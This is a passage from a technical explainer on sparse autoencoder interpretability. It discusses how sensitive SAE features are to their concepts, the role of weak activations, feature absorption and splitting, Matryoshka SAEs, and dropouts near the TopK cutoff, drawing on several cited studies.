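A small increase is expected because reconstruction error is squared. Dropping a correct activation of 1 adds about 1 to the error, while dropping an activation of 9 adds about 81. In the interference example, the threshold removes 150 of the 950 correct firings, or 16%, but these contribute only 0.4% of the sum of squared correct activations. A small increase in reconstruction error can therefore accompany a considerable loss of sensitivity, and it is little evidence of whether the model uses the weak activations.

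A better test is to remove the weak activations and check whether the model's predictions get worse. If these activations only reproduce noise, the reconstruction should get less accurate but the predictions should not change. In an early experiment on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, removing the weakest activations halved the number of active features and raised the model's prediction loss by about 0.08. The increase was small, but the predictions got worse along with the reconstruction, so the weak activations weren't pure noise.

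### Effect per input and total effect

Templeton and colleagues hold that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most. Oikarinen and Weng argue that a description of only the highest activations misses most of what a neuron does.

Bricken and colleagues have some direct evidence for the first claim. They set their Arabic feature to zero in texts where it was active at one of two levels, one about half the other. This made the model worse at predicting Arabic script at both levels, especially the higher one. Even the lower level was well above the feature's weakest activations, so the experiment doesn't show what those do.

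Oikarinen and Weng studied ResNet-50, the image classifier with the skiing-and-dogs neuron. They set each of its channels to zero in turn and measured the effect on every picture in ImageNet's validation set. For a channel k and a picture x, they define the impact as

Iₖ(x) = (ΔAcc − ΔL) / 2

ΔAcc is 1 if the network classifies the picture correctly only with the channel, −1 if it does so only without it, and 0 otherwise. This is divided by the number of pictures the intact network classifies correctly. The loss is higher when the network gives the correct class a lower probability. ΔL is the loss with the channel minus the loss without it, divided by the network's total loss. A positive impact means the channel helped.

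They then rank the pictures by the channel's average activation. Top Impact is the share of all impact that comes from the highest fraction β of the pictures:

TI(β) = sum of |Iₖ| over the top fraction β / sum of |Iₖ| over all pictures

The top 10% of pictures had an average Top Impact of 31%, compared with the 10% they would have if every picture mattered equally. The top 0.2% accounted for 1.5% of the impact, and the top half accounted for 77%.

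Splitting these figures into separate bands shows how both claims can be true. In the last column, a value of 1 is the average impact of a picture.

| Pictures, ranked by activation | Share of total impact | Impact per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 1.5% | 7.6 |
| Next 1.8% | 8.7% | 4.8 |
| Next 8% | 21.2% | 2.7 |
| Next 40% | 46.0% | 1.2 |
| Bottom half | 22.5% | 0.45 |

A picture in the top 0.2% has about 17 times the impact of one in the bottom half. But the bottom half has 250 times as many pictures, so its total impact is about 15 times that of the top 0.2%. The last column is the relevant one for understanding what a strong activation does on one input, and the middle column is the relevant one for explaining most of what the channel does across the dataset.

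The balance also changes with depth. The top half of the pictures carried 55% of the impact in the network's first layer and 85% in the last group of layers.

The measure may overstate the importance of low activations because it ignores the sign of the impact. If removing a channel slightly raises the loss on half of the weakly activating pictures and lowers it by the same amount on the other half, the average loss on these pictures stays the same. But all the small changes still add to their share of the impact.

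### Do the results apply to SAE features?

A channel's activation on a picture is an average over many positions, so it is rarely exactly zero, and setting it to zero changes something on almost every picture. An SAE feature is already zero on most tokens, so setting it to zero there changes nothing. If it fires on 0.1% of tokens, the top 0.1% must account for all of its direct impact, however that impact is divided between strong and weak firings. A fair comparison would rank only the tokens on which the feature fires.

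Zero is an SAE feature's normal value, but it may be unusual for a channel that is nearly always somewhat active. When such a channel is set to zero, some of the effect on ordinary pictures could come from putting the network into an unfamiliar state. Replacing the channel's activation with its average instead would reduce this problem and would probably give less weight to pictures near the middle of the range.

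Weak activations could still account for most of an SAE feature's total effect, because there are so many of them. The invented unit from earlier had 10,000 firings at an activation of 1 and only 1,111 at higher levels. If the effect of a firing is proportional to its activation, the weakest band supplies 74% of the total effect. If it is proportional to the square of the activation, the share falls to 45%. To find out which assumption is closer to the truth, one would have to remove a feature's activations one band at a time and measure the effect of each removal.

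Haider and colleagues similarly removed only the activation range associated with one topic. This harmed other topics less than removing the whole units did, so the activations outside the range must have been useful for those topics. But these were hidden-state units, which are active almost all the time, and a topic's range could lie anywhere from the bottom of the scale to the top, so the activations outside it were not necessarily weak.

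Removing one feature at a time may also mislead us about what happens when many features lose their weak activations together. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) split the contributions of 50 important SAE features into two parts, one along the direction in which the model's activity varies most and one at right angles to it. When the experimenters removed the features one at a time, the part at right angles accounted for most of the damage in all nine models tested. When they removed the contributions together, the part along that direction did more damage, raising the loss by 4.43, compared with 1.98 for the part at right angles.

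The study concerns whole features, but the same could happen with weak activations. Removing them from one feature might hardly affect the model's predictions, but using a threshold to remove them from every feature could make those predictions noticeably worse.

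## Does the unit fire whenever the concept is present?

Reading all of a unit's activations, even the weak ones, can't show how often the unit misses its concept, because a missed instance has an activation of zero and never appears among the examples. Researchers at first had sensitivity figures only for a few features with convenient proxies, but a method published in 2025 made it possible to test thousands. The results suggest that most features fire on most texts that closely resemble their examples, but the method also found features with clear meanings that rarely fire on such texts.

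### Searching where the unit is silent

One can measure specificity by reading a sample of the unit's firings. Measuring sensitivity requires a sample of the concept's occurrences, including those where the unit is silent, which are hard to find because nearly all silent tokens are unrelated to the concept. In the invented Arabic example, the unit was silent on 999,000 tokens, of which 490 were Arabic. Reading all 1,000 firings would give the exact specificity, but a random sample of 1,000 silent tokens would contain about 0.5 Arabic tokens on average and would have a 61% chance of containing none.

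A program can search the silent tokens for Arabic script, but most concepts have no such program. For those, a person or a language model can write passages about the concept. This can produce any number of instances, but probably not in their natural proportions. Most passages written on request about the Golden Gate Bridge will name it, whereas ordinary text also contains traffic reports and stories that just mention "the bridge". A unit that fires only on the full name would therefore detect a larger share of the instances in the written passages than in ordinary text. Templeton and colleagues report that they had trouble quantifying sensitivity partly because it is difficult to write such text "in an unbiased fashion".

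They also point out that a feature may represent something narrower than its label. The feature then looks insensitive, like the unit labeled "animal" that fired only on pets. The right label is harder to work out for more abstract concepts.

### Correlations with a proxy

Bricken and colleagues calculated the first figures, for the four features they had built proxies for. They used the Pearson correlation between each feature's activation and its proxy. This correlation is 1 if the two rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

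| Concept | Correlation | Known mismatches |
|---|---|---|
| DNA | 0.80 | The proxy rejects DNA written with spaces or punctuation. The feature may miss the first few tokens of a sequence. |
| Arabic script | 0.74 | The feature misses some instances of the prefix "al-" and the first part of characters split between tokens. |
| Hebrew | 0.55 | The proxy rejects spaces and punctuation within Hebrew text. The feature may miss the first part of split characters. |
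| Base64 | 0.38 | The proxy accepts hexadecimal. The feature misses single digits within base64 strings. |

A correlation mixes specificity with sensitivity. If the concept is rare and the unit always fires at the same strength, then approximately

correlation = √(specificity × sensitivity)

For the invented Arabic unit, the correlation is √(0.81 × 0.62), or 0.71. It would be the same if the two figures were swapped, or if the unit never missed any Arabic but half of its firings were wrong.

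The correlation also depends on how much the strength of the unit's activations varies. A unit that fires on every Arabic token and on nothing else would have a correlation of only about 0.71 if its activations followed an exponential distribution, like those of the curve detector 3b:379, because the proxy for Arabic has only two values and can't track differences between weak and strong activations. So we can't use the real Arabic feature's correlation of 0.74, which Bricken and colleagues reasonably call substantial, to work out what share of Arabic text the feature misses.

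In a random sample of text, the Arabic feature failed to fire on five instances of "al-", the equivalent of "the". When a character is split into two tokens, the feature typically fires only on the second, so the first counts as a miss if sensitivity is measured by token but not if it is measured by character. Other features fire on both "al-" and these first tokens, so the model's activity there still contains information about Arabic.

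Base64 has the lowest correlation, 0.38, and Bricken and colleagues attribute most of the shortfall to a proxy that is too broad. Each hexadecimal string the proxy accepts counts as a miss for the base64 feature. If the feature fired on all real base64 and nothing else, always at the same strength, that correlation would mean real base64 made up only 0.38², or 14%, of the text the proxy accepted. Bricken and colleagues don't report the actual share, so we can't tell how much of the shortfall the broad proxy explains.

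### The same sentence in other languages

Templeton and colleagues had no proxy for the Golden Gate Bridge, but they made one basic check. They took the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and removed any English in brackets. The bridge feature fired strongly on every sentence, and no other feature had a higher average activation on any of them.

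This is good evidence that the feature isn't just responding to the English name. It is weaker evidence of high sensitivity, because a feature that fired on only 61% of mentions would still fire on six random mentions in a row about one time in 20. The sentences also weren't random, since an encyclopedia's definition of the bridge is about as central an example as possible.

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, ran a more controlled test on Gemma 3 27B, a later Google model, using 300 sentences with professional translations into Russian and Serbian. Serbian is useful here because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a program can convert text from one to the other without changing a word.

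For each sentence, Karne selected features that fired on both the English original and a reworded Russian version, and kept those whose labels described content rather than, say, punctuation. The labels came from Neuronpedia, a public directory of features. Karne then counted how often these features failed to fire on other versions of the same sentence.

| Layer (of 62) | Missed in reworded English | Missed in Serbian |
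|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 21.0% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 21.5% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 24.1% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 30.1% |

One feature labelled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in Serbian Latin script but not on the same sentence in Cyrillic. At layer 53, features missed 34.6% of cases in Cyrillic and 25.6% in Latin. The words are identical in both scripts, so the difference can't come from the meaning. Karne suspects that it reflects how much text in each script the model was trained on.

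These figures only approximate sensitivities. Every feature had already fired on two versions of the sentence, so the English figures are probably higher than they would be for random instances of the concept. But Karne recorded only the features that fired on the last token, so a feature that fired at the mention of the skier in the middle of the sentence but not at the end counted as a miss.

### Filtering a large dataset

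In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Turner, Jermyn and Batson tried to sample instances of concepts from ordinary text. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens each and rate, from 0 to 10, how relevant each of the four concepts from Templeton and colleagues' study was to the snippet. With this method, the language model only has to recognise the concept, and the dataset determines how often each kind of instance appears.

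The Golden Gate Bridge appeared too rarely to test, even in about 20 million tokens. For the other three concepts, a feature counted as firing on a snippet if it fired on any of its 128 tokens. The features that had seemed convincing in the earlier study still did not fire on most of the relevant snippets. The "brain sciences" feature did not fire on a passage about how scar tissue inhibits the growth of nerve fibres, which Claude had rated 10. The "popular tourist attractions" feature did not fire on a description of Angkor Wat, rated 9.

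Rating errors could explain some of this. As in the curve study, even a low error rate among the many cases without the concept can make a unit look much less sensitive than it is. But Turner and colleagues checked samples by hand and found the ratings sound, and the nerve-fibre passage seems clearly to be about brain science.

The labels are a more likely explanation. The Angkor Wat passage seems to come from a documentary about a king's vision for the temple, and it doesn't mention tourists. Another feature in the same SAE, which responds to the history of tourist attractions, fired on every snippet that Claude rated 9 or 10 for this concept. For brain sciences, the most sensitive feature responded to descriptions of experiments on human subjects, which aren't always about the brain. The original three features were within the top 10% of all features by sensitivity to their concepts, but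 far from the most sensitive.

### Writing new texts without a label

Tian and colleagues avoid the label altogether. Their test has four steps:

1. Run the model on 2 million tokens and collect 15 texts that activate the feature. Ten are the strongest examples, and the other five are drawn at random, with stronger activations more likely to be picked. Each text is the activating token with ten tokens on either side.
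2. Show these to GPT-4.1-mini with the activating tokens marked, and have it write ten new texts that share whatever the examples have in common and vary in the same ways.
3. Run the new texts through the model and the SAE.
4. Calculate the share of them on which the feature fires. This is the feature's sensitivity score.

One feature fires on the word "resource" in programming text, such as a question about Java's equivalent of a "resource folder" in JavaScript. For this feature, the language model wrote a question about the resource directory of a Python application. When Tian and colleagues added an automatically written label to the prompt, the new texts activated the features less often, apparently because some labels were too general.

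Tian and colleagues applied the test to an SAE with about a million features, trained on activations from the middle of Gemma 2 2B. Of 10,000 randomly chosen features, 2,061 met the conditions for testing, and most of these scored well. They also had an interpretability score for each feature, which measures how well a language model can use the feature's label to predict where the feature fires. Of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with a sensitivity of 0.2 or less.

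The paper says "many" interpretable features have poor sensitivity, although 6% do, and under 2% have very poor sensitivity. Chance explains little of this. Each feature was tested on only ten texts, so a feature with a true sensitivity of 86% will sometimes score 0.5 or less. But among 1,347 such features, that should happen about ten times, and a score of 0.2 or less should almost never occur.

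The language model may have written bad texts. To check, people rated 102 texts without knowing their source, comparing each one with real examples for a feature. All the features had high interpretability scores.

| Source of the text | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Written for the feature, but didn't activate it | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable" from the examples, and one text "unrelated" |
| Real text that activated the feature | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable" |
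| Written for a different feature | 16 | all "weakly related" or "unrelated" |

So the failed texts looked almost as good as real ones. The 83% is a rough figure because there were only 24 real texts, and at least one rater was an author of the study. Still, mostly bad texts would have given a very different result.

It's less clear whether the features themselves are at fault. The raters could judge only what people notice. A feature might respond to some property of its examples that neither they nor GPT-4.1-mini picked up, and fire on every text that has it. The only problem would then be that nobody can describe the feature properly. This makes little difference to someone who has to rely on a description, because the feature still fails to fire on texts that seem to fit.

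### What the test leaves out

The scores are probably too high for the concept as a whole. Two-thirds of the examples are the feature's strongest, so the new texts tend to resemble those. For the invented unit with 11,111 firings, the ten strongest examples would all have activations of about 7 or more and be the top 0.1% of firings. Most of the five random examples would come from the weakest band, which helps, but a language model looking for a common pattern may well follow the ten strongest. If neuron 136 were a feature in this test, the new texts would mostly be about skiing, and the score would barely measure its response to dogs.

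The new texts are also short and usually about one thing. Real passages often combine several concepts, which can stop a feature from firing. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) used synthetic data with known concepts to compare the features that fired for each concept alone with those that fired when the concepts were combined. Few unexpected features fired for the combinations, but some expected ones did not fire. The effect was mild, as typically more than 80% of the expected features still fired.

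Tian and colleagues' test counts any activation above zero as a success, however weak. Chance firings add little to the score, because the average feature in this SAE fires on about one token in 10,000 and so would fire somewhere in a random 20-token text only 0.2% of the time. But a feature that fires at full strength on its real examples and only weakly on the new ones would still get a perfect score. *SAGE* (2025) and *SAEExplainer* (2026), which generate texts from a label, count a success only when the activation exceeds half of the feature's maximum. The invented Arabic unit has a sensitivity of 62% if any activation counts, but between 15% and 37% if the activation has to exceed half of the unit's maximum of 15.

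Some features score too low instead. In about 30% of the new texts, five or fewer tokens came before the one that was supposed to activate the feature. Failures were more common in these texts, probably because the model had so little context. Eight of the interpretable features had a sensitivity of exactly zero, and for three of them the likely cause is that the new texts began with the trigger.

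The largest gap is in which features get tested. Tian and colleagues required at least 15 activating examples in 2 million tokens, which rules out rare features. They also required that at least 90% of a feature's own examples still activate it when cut to about 21 tokens. Without this rule, a feature that needs a long context would fail even if the new texts were good. But the rule leaves mostly simple features, and it removes more features from larger SAEs.

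### Do larger SAEs have less sensitive features?

Tian and colleagues compared 29 SAEs of different sizes, all trained on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B.

| Features in the SAE | Share excluded from the test | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 65,000 | 51% | 0.92 to 0.94 |
| 1 million | 79% | 0.85 to 0.87 |

The share of new texts that a feature misses therefore roughly doubles, from 6–8% to 13–15%. The increase persisted when Tian and colleagues changed the 90% rule and when they reweighted the features to give every SAE the same mix of common and rare ones. They also found it in smaller SAEs of seven designs. One suspected cause is absorption, in which a more specific feature fires in place of a general one.

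The size of the fall is uncertain because the test excludes many features. At a million features, it covers only the fifth that work best on short texts, yet these are still less sensitive than the half tested at 65,000. If the excluded features are less sensitive than the rest, which seems plausible but is untested, the real fall is larger.

Among SAEs of the same size, those with more active features per token had slightly higher sensitivity. *SynthSAEBench* shows the same pattern on synthetic data, where one can count every miss, but specificity fell as sensitivity rose. This makes sense if a feature that fires more readily detects its concept more often but also fires more often when the concept is absent.

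More recently, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*. They take a text on which a feature fires, paraphrase it, and check whether the feature still fires. They trained SAEs on GPT-2 with every combination of three sizes and three limits on the number of active features. The average sensitivity of relatively rare features, which fire on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, was as follows:

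| What changed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Size: 3,072, then 6,144, then 12,288 features | 0.575, 0.589, 0.570 |
| Active features allowed: 32, then 64, then 128 | 0.645, 0.591, 0.497 |

Size made almost no difference here, but allowing more features to be active made these features less reliable. The proposed explanation involves the cutoff that selects the active features.

The two studies differ in too many ways for one to refute the other. The largest of these GPT-2 SAEs has less than a fifth as many features as the smallest of the 29 in Tian and colleagues' main comparison. The paraphrase test averages the model's activity over a whole text before applying the SAE, so it can't detect a feature that fires on a single word. When the same team kept the limit at 64 on Gemma 2 9B and quadrupled the size to 65,536 features, sensitivity did fall, from 0.672 to 0.647.

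Their sensitivity scores also depended heavily on the sample of texts. The rare features of the largest GPT-2 SAEs scored 0.585 on 148 paraphrase pairs. On a second set of 1,712 pairs, the same SAEs scored 0.467, a bigger drop than the one Tian and colleagues found between 65,000 features and a million.

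## Why do units miss instances of their own concept?

An SAE feature can fail to activate on an instance of its concept even when the model's activity clearly contains that concept. Sometimes another feature activates instead. In other cases the feature responds, but its score is just too low for the SAE to count it as active.

### One concept divided among several features

The Arabic script feature does not fire on some instances of the prefix "al-", but another Arabic feature fires on them. These instances count as misses only if we expect one feature to cover the entire script.

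Researchers call this division feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* gives an example from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. In one SAE with about 16,000 features, feature 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and feature 7657 fires on tokens that start with a capital "L". If both are labeled "starts with L", each misses the tokens that the other fires on.

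To detect such splits, the study fits a probe to the single feature that best predicts the letter, then to the best two, and so on. For "L", the second feature raises F1 by about 0.08, while each later one adds less than 0.01. The study counts any gain above 0.03 as a split.

Feature splitting can help or hurt a label, depending on how broad the label is. Suppose a dataset has 100 maths texts, 20 of which are about algebra. One SAE has a general feature that fires on all 100, and another has a feature that fires only on the 20 algebra texts.

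| Feature | Label | Specificity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | maths | 100% | 100% |
| General | algebra | 20% | 100% |
| Narrow | maths | 100% | 20% |
| Narrow | algebra | 100% | 100% |

Someone looking for algebra is better off with the narrow feature, and someone looking for maths is worse off.

### Feature absorption

When a feature splits cleanly, each resulting feature has its own simple label. In feature absorption, a general feature remains but fails to activate on some instances of its concept, and these exceptions can't be predicted from its label. *A is for Absorption* demonstrated this with the first letters of words, where the correct answer is always clear.

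The experimenters gave Gemma 2 2B a few worked examples followed by a prompt such as "dog has the first letter:" and recorded the model's activity at the word "dog". For each letter, they trained a probe on this activity and picked the SAE feature whose encoder weights were most similar to the probe. The features did not match the probes' accuracy in any of the Gemma Scope SAEs tested.

Feature 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with "S" and has an F1 of 0.81. It fires on most such words but not on "short", although the model can spell "short" and the probe classifies it correctly. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead.

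Feature 1085 also supplies the missing information about the first letter. Its output direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the figure for feature 6510. But it fires about five times as strongly as feature 6510, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction. Setting it to zero reduced the model's preference for the answer "S" far more than zeroing any other feature. After the experimenters removed just the part of feature 1085 that pointed in the probe's direction, setting the feature to zero had no significant effect.

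To measure how common absorption is, the study looks for words that the probe classifies correctly but that activate none of the main features for the letter. It counts such a word as a case of absorption if one other feature has by far the largest effect on the model's answer and has a direction at least slightly similar to the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly. This is probably an underestimate, since it leaves out cases in which several features together represent the letter or the main feature still activates weakly.

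Absorption occurred in every SAE the study tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active features. First-letter features tended to have high specificity and low sensitivity in SAEs with few active features, and the reverse in SAEs with many.

### Why training favours absorption

Absorption gives a lower training loss than the arrangement a person would choose. Suppose that every algebra text is also a maths text. Let m and a be perpendicular vectors of length 1, and let the model's activity be m on an ordinary maths text and m + a on an algebra text. An SAE has one feature for maths and one for algebra. Each feature takes the dot product of the activity with its input direction, replaces a negative result with zero, and adds that multiple of its output direction to the reconstruction.

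| | Separate features | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Maths feature, input direction | m | m − a |
| Maths feature, output direction | m | m |
| Algebra feature, input direction | a | a |
| Algebra feature, output direction | a | m + a |
| Activations on an ordinary maths text | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Activations on an algebra text | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Reconstruction of an algebra text | m + a | m + a |

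With absorption, the maths feature's activation on an algebra text is (m − a)·(m + a) = 1 − 1 = 0. The algebra feature compensates by adding both m and a to the reconstruction. The features reconstruct every text perfectly with or without absorption, so only the sparsity penalty can favour one arrangement over the other.

If the penalty is λ times the sum of the activations, the 80 ordinary maths texts add 80λ to the penalty with or without absorption. The 20 algebra texts add 40λ if the maths and algebra features both fire on them, but 20λ if absorption leaves only the algebra feature firing. Training therefore favours absorption, which lowers the maths feature's sensitivity from 100% to 80% but leaves its specificity at 100%.

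Many SAEs keep every output direction at length 1. The algebra feature then has to fire at √2, or about 1.41, to add m + a, but this penalty is still smaller than the total of 2 for separate features. If the penalty instead counts active features, absorption reduces it from 2 to 1. A TopK SAE has no such penalty and allows a fixed number of active features, so absorption leaves room for another feature that can improve the reconstruction. *A is for Absorption* found the same pattern in toy SAEs of a closely related type.

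Absorption can also be partial. For any δ between 0 and 1, let the maths feature's input direction be m − δa and the algebra feature's output direction be a + δm. The reconstruction is still perfect, and the sparsity penalty on an algebra text is (2 − δ)λ, which falls as δ increases. When δ is below 1, the maths feature still fires on algebra texts, but only with activation 1 − δ.

Some of a feature's weak activations are clear instances of its concept that another feature mostly represents. A threshold that removes weak activations would turn these into misses. In one toy model where the general concept's strength varied, the feature for that concept fired at 0.22 when the general and specific concepts were both at full strength. It fired at 0.12 when the general concept's strength fell to 0.9, and did not fire at 0.75.

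The specific concept doesn't have to imply the general one every time. When 5% of its occurrences came without the general concept, the general feature still fired at only 0.67 when both were present. Concepts that occurred independently showed no absorption. (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use the same word for a nearly opposite outcome, in which one general direction replaces the specific features.)

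### Matryoshka SAEs

The best-known remedy is to train nested subsets of the dictionary to reconstruct the model's activity on their own. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 65,536 features this way, requiring a separate reconstruction from the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 features, as well as from the full set.

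In the maths example, suppose the small dictionary contains the maths feature but not the algebra feature. On an algebra text, the small dictionary misses only a if the maths feature fires, a squared error of 1, and misses m + a if it doesn't, an error of 2. Absorption still reduces the sparsity penalty by λ in each dictionary, but it now adds 1 to the reconstruction error. It therefore lowers the total loss only if λ is above 0.5, and the toy model in *A is for Absorption* used 0.00003.

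Bussmann and colleagues compared these SAEs with BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the highest activations across a batch of inputs instead of a fixed number for each input. Both kinds averaged 40 active features per token.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Training took about 50% longer. Reconstruction was slightly worse, as one would expect if absorption helped the ordinary SAEs reconstruct more with the same number of active features.

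In a small model trained on children's stories, an SAE with 300 features had one that fired on words such as "she" and "girl" and on the names "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on either name, because each name had its own feature. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features had separate features for "Lily" and "Sue", as well as one for female names in general that fired on all of them.

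The remedy has a side effect that Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call hedging in *Feature Hedging*. The inner dictionaries are very narrow SAEs, and a narrow SAE mixes correlated concepts because it can't give each its own feature. In their toy SAE with one feature, where a specific concept was present in 20% of the general concept's occurrences, the feature's direction was about a quarter as similar to the specific concept as to the general one. Mixing the two concepts lowered the reconstruction error, so a stronger sparsity penalty didn't prevent it.

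This kind of hedging doesn't reduce specificity if the specific concept always implies the general one, as algebra implies maths. If the two are only correlated, the feature may also fire when the second concept occurs alone, so a Matryoshka SAE could gain sensitivity but lose specificity. Chanin and colleagues found that adjusting how much each inner dictionary counts during training improves the balance, but both problems remain.

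The tradeoff seems worthwhile so far, since Matryoshka SAEs had the highest F1 of the five types tested in *SynthSAEBench* despite their poor reconstruction. On language models, though, most direct evidence about absorption comes from first-letter concepts, which may not be typical. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of related concepts and measures partial absorption.

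Tian and colleagues measure sensitivity by having a language model write new texts like a feature's examples, and they find no advantage for Matryoshka SAEs over BatchTopK SAEs. For SAEs with 65,000 features trained on Gemma 2 2B, both types average 0.98, after excluding features that don't fire reliably on shortened examples. One reason may be that this test is poorly suited to finding absorption. If a maths feature doesn't fire on algebra, none of its examples will be about algebra, and the language model is told not to introduce kinds of variation that the examples lack, so the feature could get a perfect score without being tested on algebra.

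But Tian and colleagues also found that wider Matryoshka SAEs were less sensitive than narrower ones, as was true of every other SAE type they tested. Absorption may therefore not be the main reason sensitivity falls with width.

### Features near the cutoff

A feature's activation can also drop to zero when its score barely changes. A TopK SAE calculates a score for every feature, keeps the k highest and sets the others to zero. Suppose k is 3 and the four highest scores are 4.0, 2.5, 1.02 and 1.00, so the third feature is active. If rewording the text changes the last two scores to 1.00 and 1.01, the third feature now ranks fourth and its activation drops from 1.02 to zero.

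In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, the 2026 study that tested features on paraphrases, Huang and colleagues argue that this explains many misses. In their GPT-2 SAEs, the sensitivity of the features they call rare fell by 14.8 percentage points as k rose from 32 to 128, even though reconstruction improved, with squared error in the largest SAEs falling from 1.35 to 0.89. Scores near the cutoff also moved closer together. The gap between the last score kept and the first one rejected was below 0.01 for 10% of texts when k was 32 and for 54% when it was 128.

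They then sorted about 38,000 firings, from features of all frequencies, into eight equal groups by how far the feature's score was above the cutoff. Here are four of the groups, with k at 128.

| Distance above the cutoff | Average rank in the original | Average rank in the paraphrase | Features that dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.16 | 120 | 156 | 94.1% |
| 0.56 to 0.88 | 72 | 99 | 67.7% |
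| 1.31 to 2.10 | 41 | 57 | 20.3% |
| Above 4.47 | 10 | 13 | 0.6% |

Paraphrasing the text eliminated 51% of firings on average across all eight groups. The paper also reports a 73% chance that a firing that disappeared was closer to the cutoff than one that survived. The eight groups imply about 90%, so it is unclear how well distance from the cutoff predicts whether a firing will disappear.

A feature can drop out even while it ranks in the top 128, because a TopK SAE also sets negative scores to zero. Huang and colleagues note that with a large k, even the kth highest score is often negative.

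The second row of the table suggests that this happens often. If the 67.7% of features that dropped out had all fallen to 129th place or lower, the remaining third would need an average rank of 37 or better to bring the overall average to 99, but their group started at an average of 72. More likely, many of the features that dropped out were still in the top 128.

A check on a JumpReLU SAE, where features don't compete to be active, supports the same conclusion. After a paraphrase, 62% of the firings closest to the threshold disappeared, compared with 1.5% of those farthest from it. Weak firings therefore seem to be fragile whatever kind of cutoff the SAE uses.

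Huang and colleagues also propose a fix, in which they give the SAE both a text and its paraphrase during training. For each feature that fires on the original, they add a penalty unless its score on the paraphrase is at least slightly higher than those of the eight features just below the cutoff. On texts not used to choose the method, this raised the sensitivity of rare features from 0.467 to 0.555, while squared error barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.888. A cruder method that widened the gap at the cutoff for every text lowered sensitivity and quadrupled the error.

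In a separate comparison, the repair raised the share of firings that survived a paraphrase from 69.0% to 75.5%, but it also raised the share of cases in which a feature fired on a paraphrase of an unrelated text, from 45.2% to 50.7%. Most of the improvement may come from features firing more readily on any text. The repair also had little effect on other models, with a gain of 1.7 points on Qwen2.5 1.5B and a loss of 0.8 points on Gemma 2 9B.

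Features that are supposed to be rare fire on nearly half of unrelated texts, which is odd. Averaging the model's activity over whole texts probably produces different scores than measuring single tokens, so the results may not apply to ordinary use.

### Are wide dictionaries or extra active features to blame?

Tian and colleagues found that features are less sensitive in wider SAEs and slightly more sensitive in SAEs with more active features. Huang and colleagues found that width hardly matters once k is fixed, and that more active features make rare features less sensitive. Their experiments differ in several ways.

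| | Tian and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SAE type | JumpReLU in the main comparison | TopK |
| Features tested | Those with at least 15 examples in 2 million tokens that still fire on shortened text | Those that fire on 0.5% to 5% of inputs |
| Test texts | New texts, modelled mostly on the strongest examples | Paraphrases of texts on which the feature fires |

The two groups of features hardly overlap. In Huang and colleagues' largest GPT-2 SAEs, about 74% of the features that ever fire do so on less than 0.5% of inputs, so the study's averages exclude them. The "rare" features are among the more common ones. The SAE that Tian and colleagues examined most closely has a million features, and about 107 are active on each token, so at most 2% of them could fire on 0.5% of tokens or more.

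The test texts probably explain much of the disagreement about active features. Huang and colleagues start from texts on which the feature already fires, and a larger k adds texts on which it fires only weakly. For example, a hypothetical feature's concept might be present in 100 texts. With a small k, the feature fires strongly on 40 of them, and still fires on 36 of those after they are paraphrased. With a larger k, it also fires weakly on another 40, and still fires on 20 of those after paraphrasing.

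| | Small k | Larger k |
|---|---|---|
| Texts on which the feature fires | 40 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Firings that survive a paraphrase | 36 of 40 (90%) | 56 of 80 (70%) |

Sensitivity to the concept has doubled, while the paraphrase score has dropped by 20 points. The strong firings are as reliable as before. Tian and colleagues' test texts depend less on weak firings. If having more active features makes it easier for a feature to fire on these texts, their score should rise, as it did. This would also fit the first-letter results, in which SAEs with more active features had higher sensitivity and lower specificity. It can't fully explain the results, because each SAE is trained separately and has different features.

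A paraphrase can also remove what a feature responds to. One of Huang and colleagues' texts describes ad blockers as "the enemy of online publishers", and the paraphrase calls them "adversaries". A feature that responds to the word "enemy" should not activate on the paraphrase, but the test counts this as a miss. In Tian and colleagues' test, by contrast, the language model sees the examples and can notice and repeat a word they all contain.

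The studies disagree less about width than they appear to. Huang and colleagues found a drop of 2.5 points on Gemma 2 9B when width increased fourfold. Tian and colleagues' averages fell by about 7 points over a sixteenfold increase, or about 3.5 points per fourfold step. Only the much smaller GPT-2 SAEs showed almost no effect.

Wider SAEs could be less sensitive partly because their features are narrower. If one SAE has a single feature for maths and another has fifty for different kinds of maths, a small change to a text is more likely to change which maths feature fires in the second SAE. The individual features would then look unreliable even if at least one of the fifty fired on every maths text. To test this, one could group neighbouring features and count a miss only when none of them fires.

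## Which scores detect both kinds of error?

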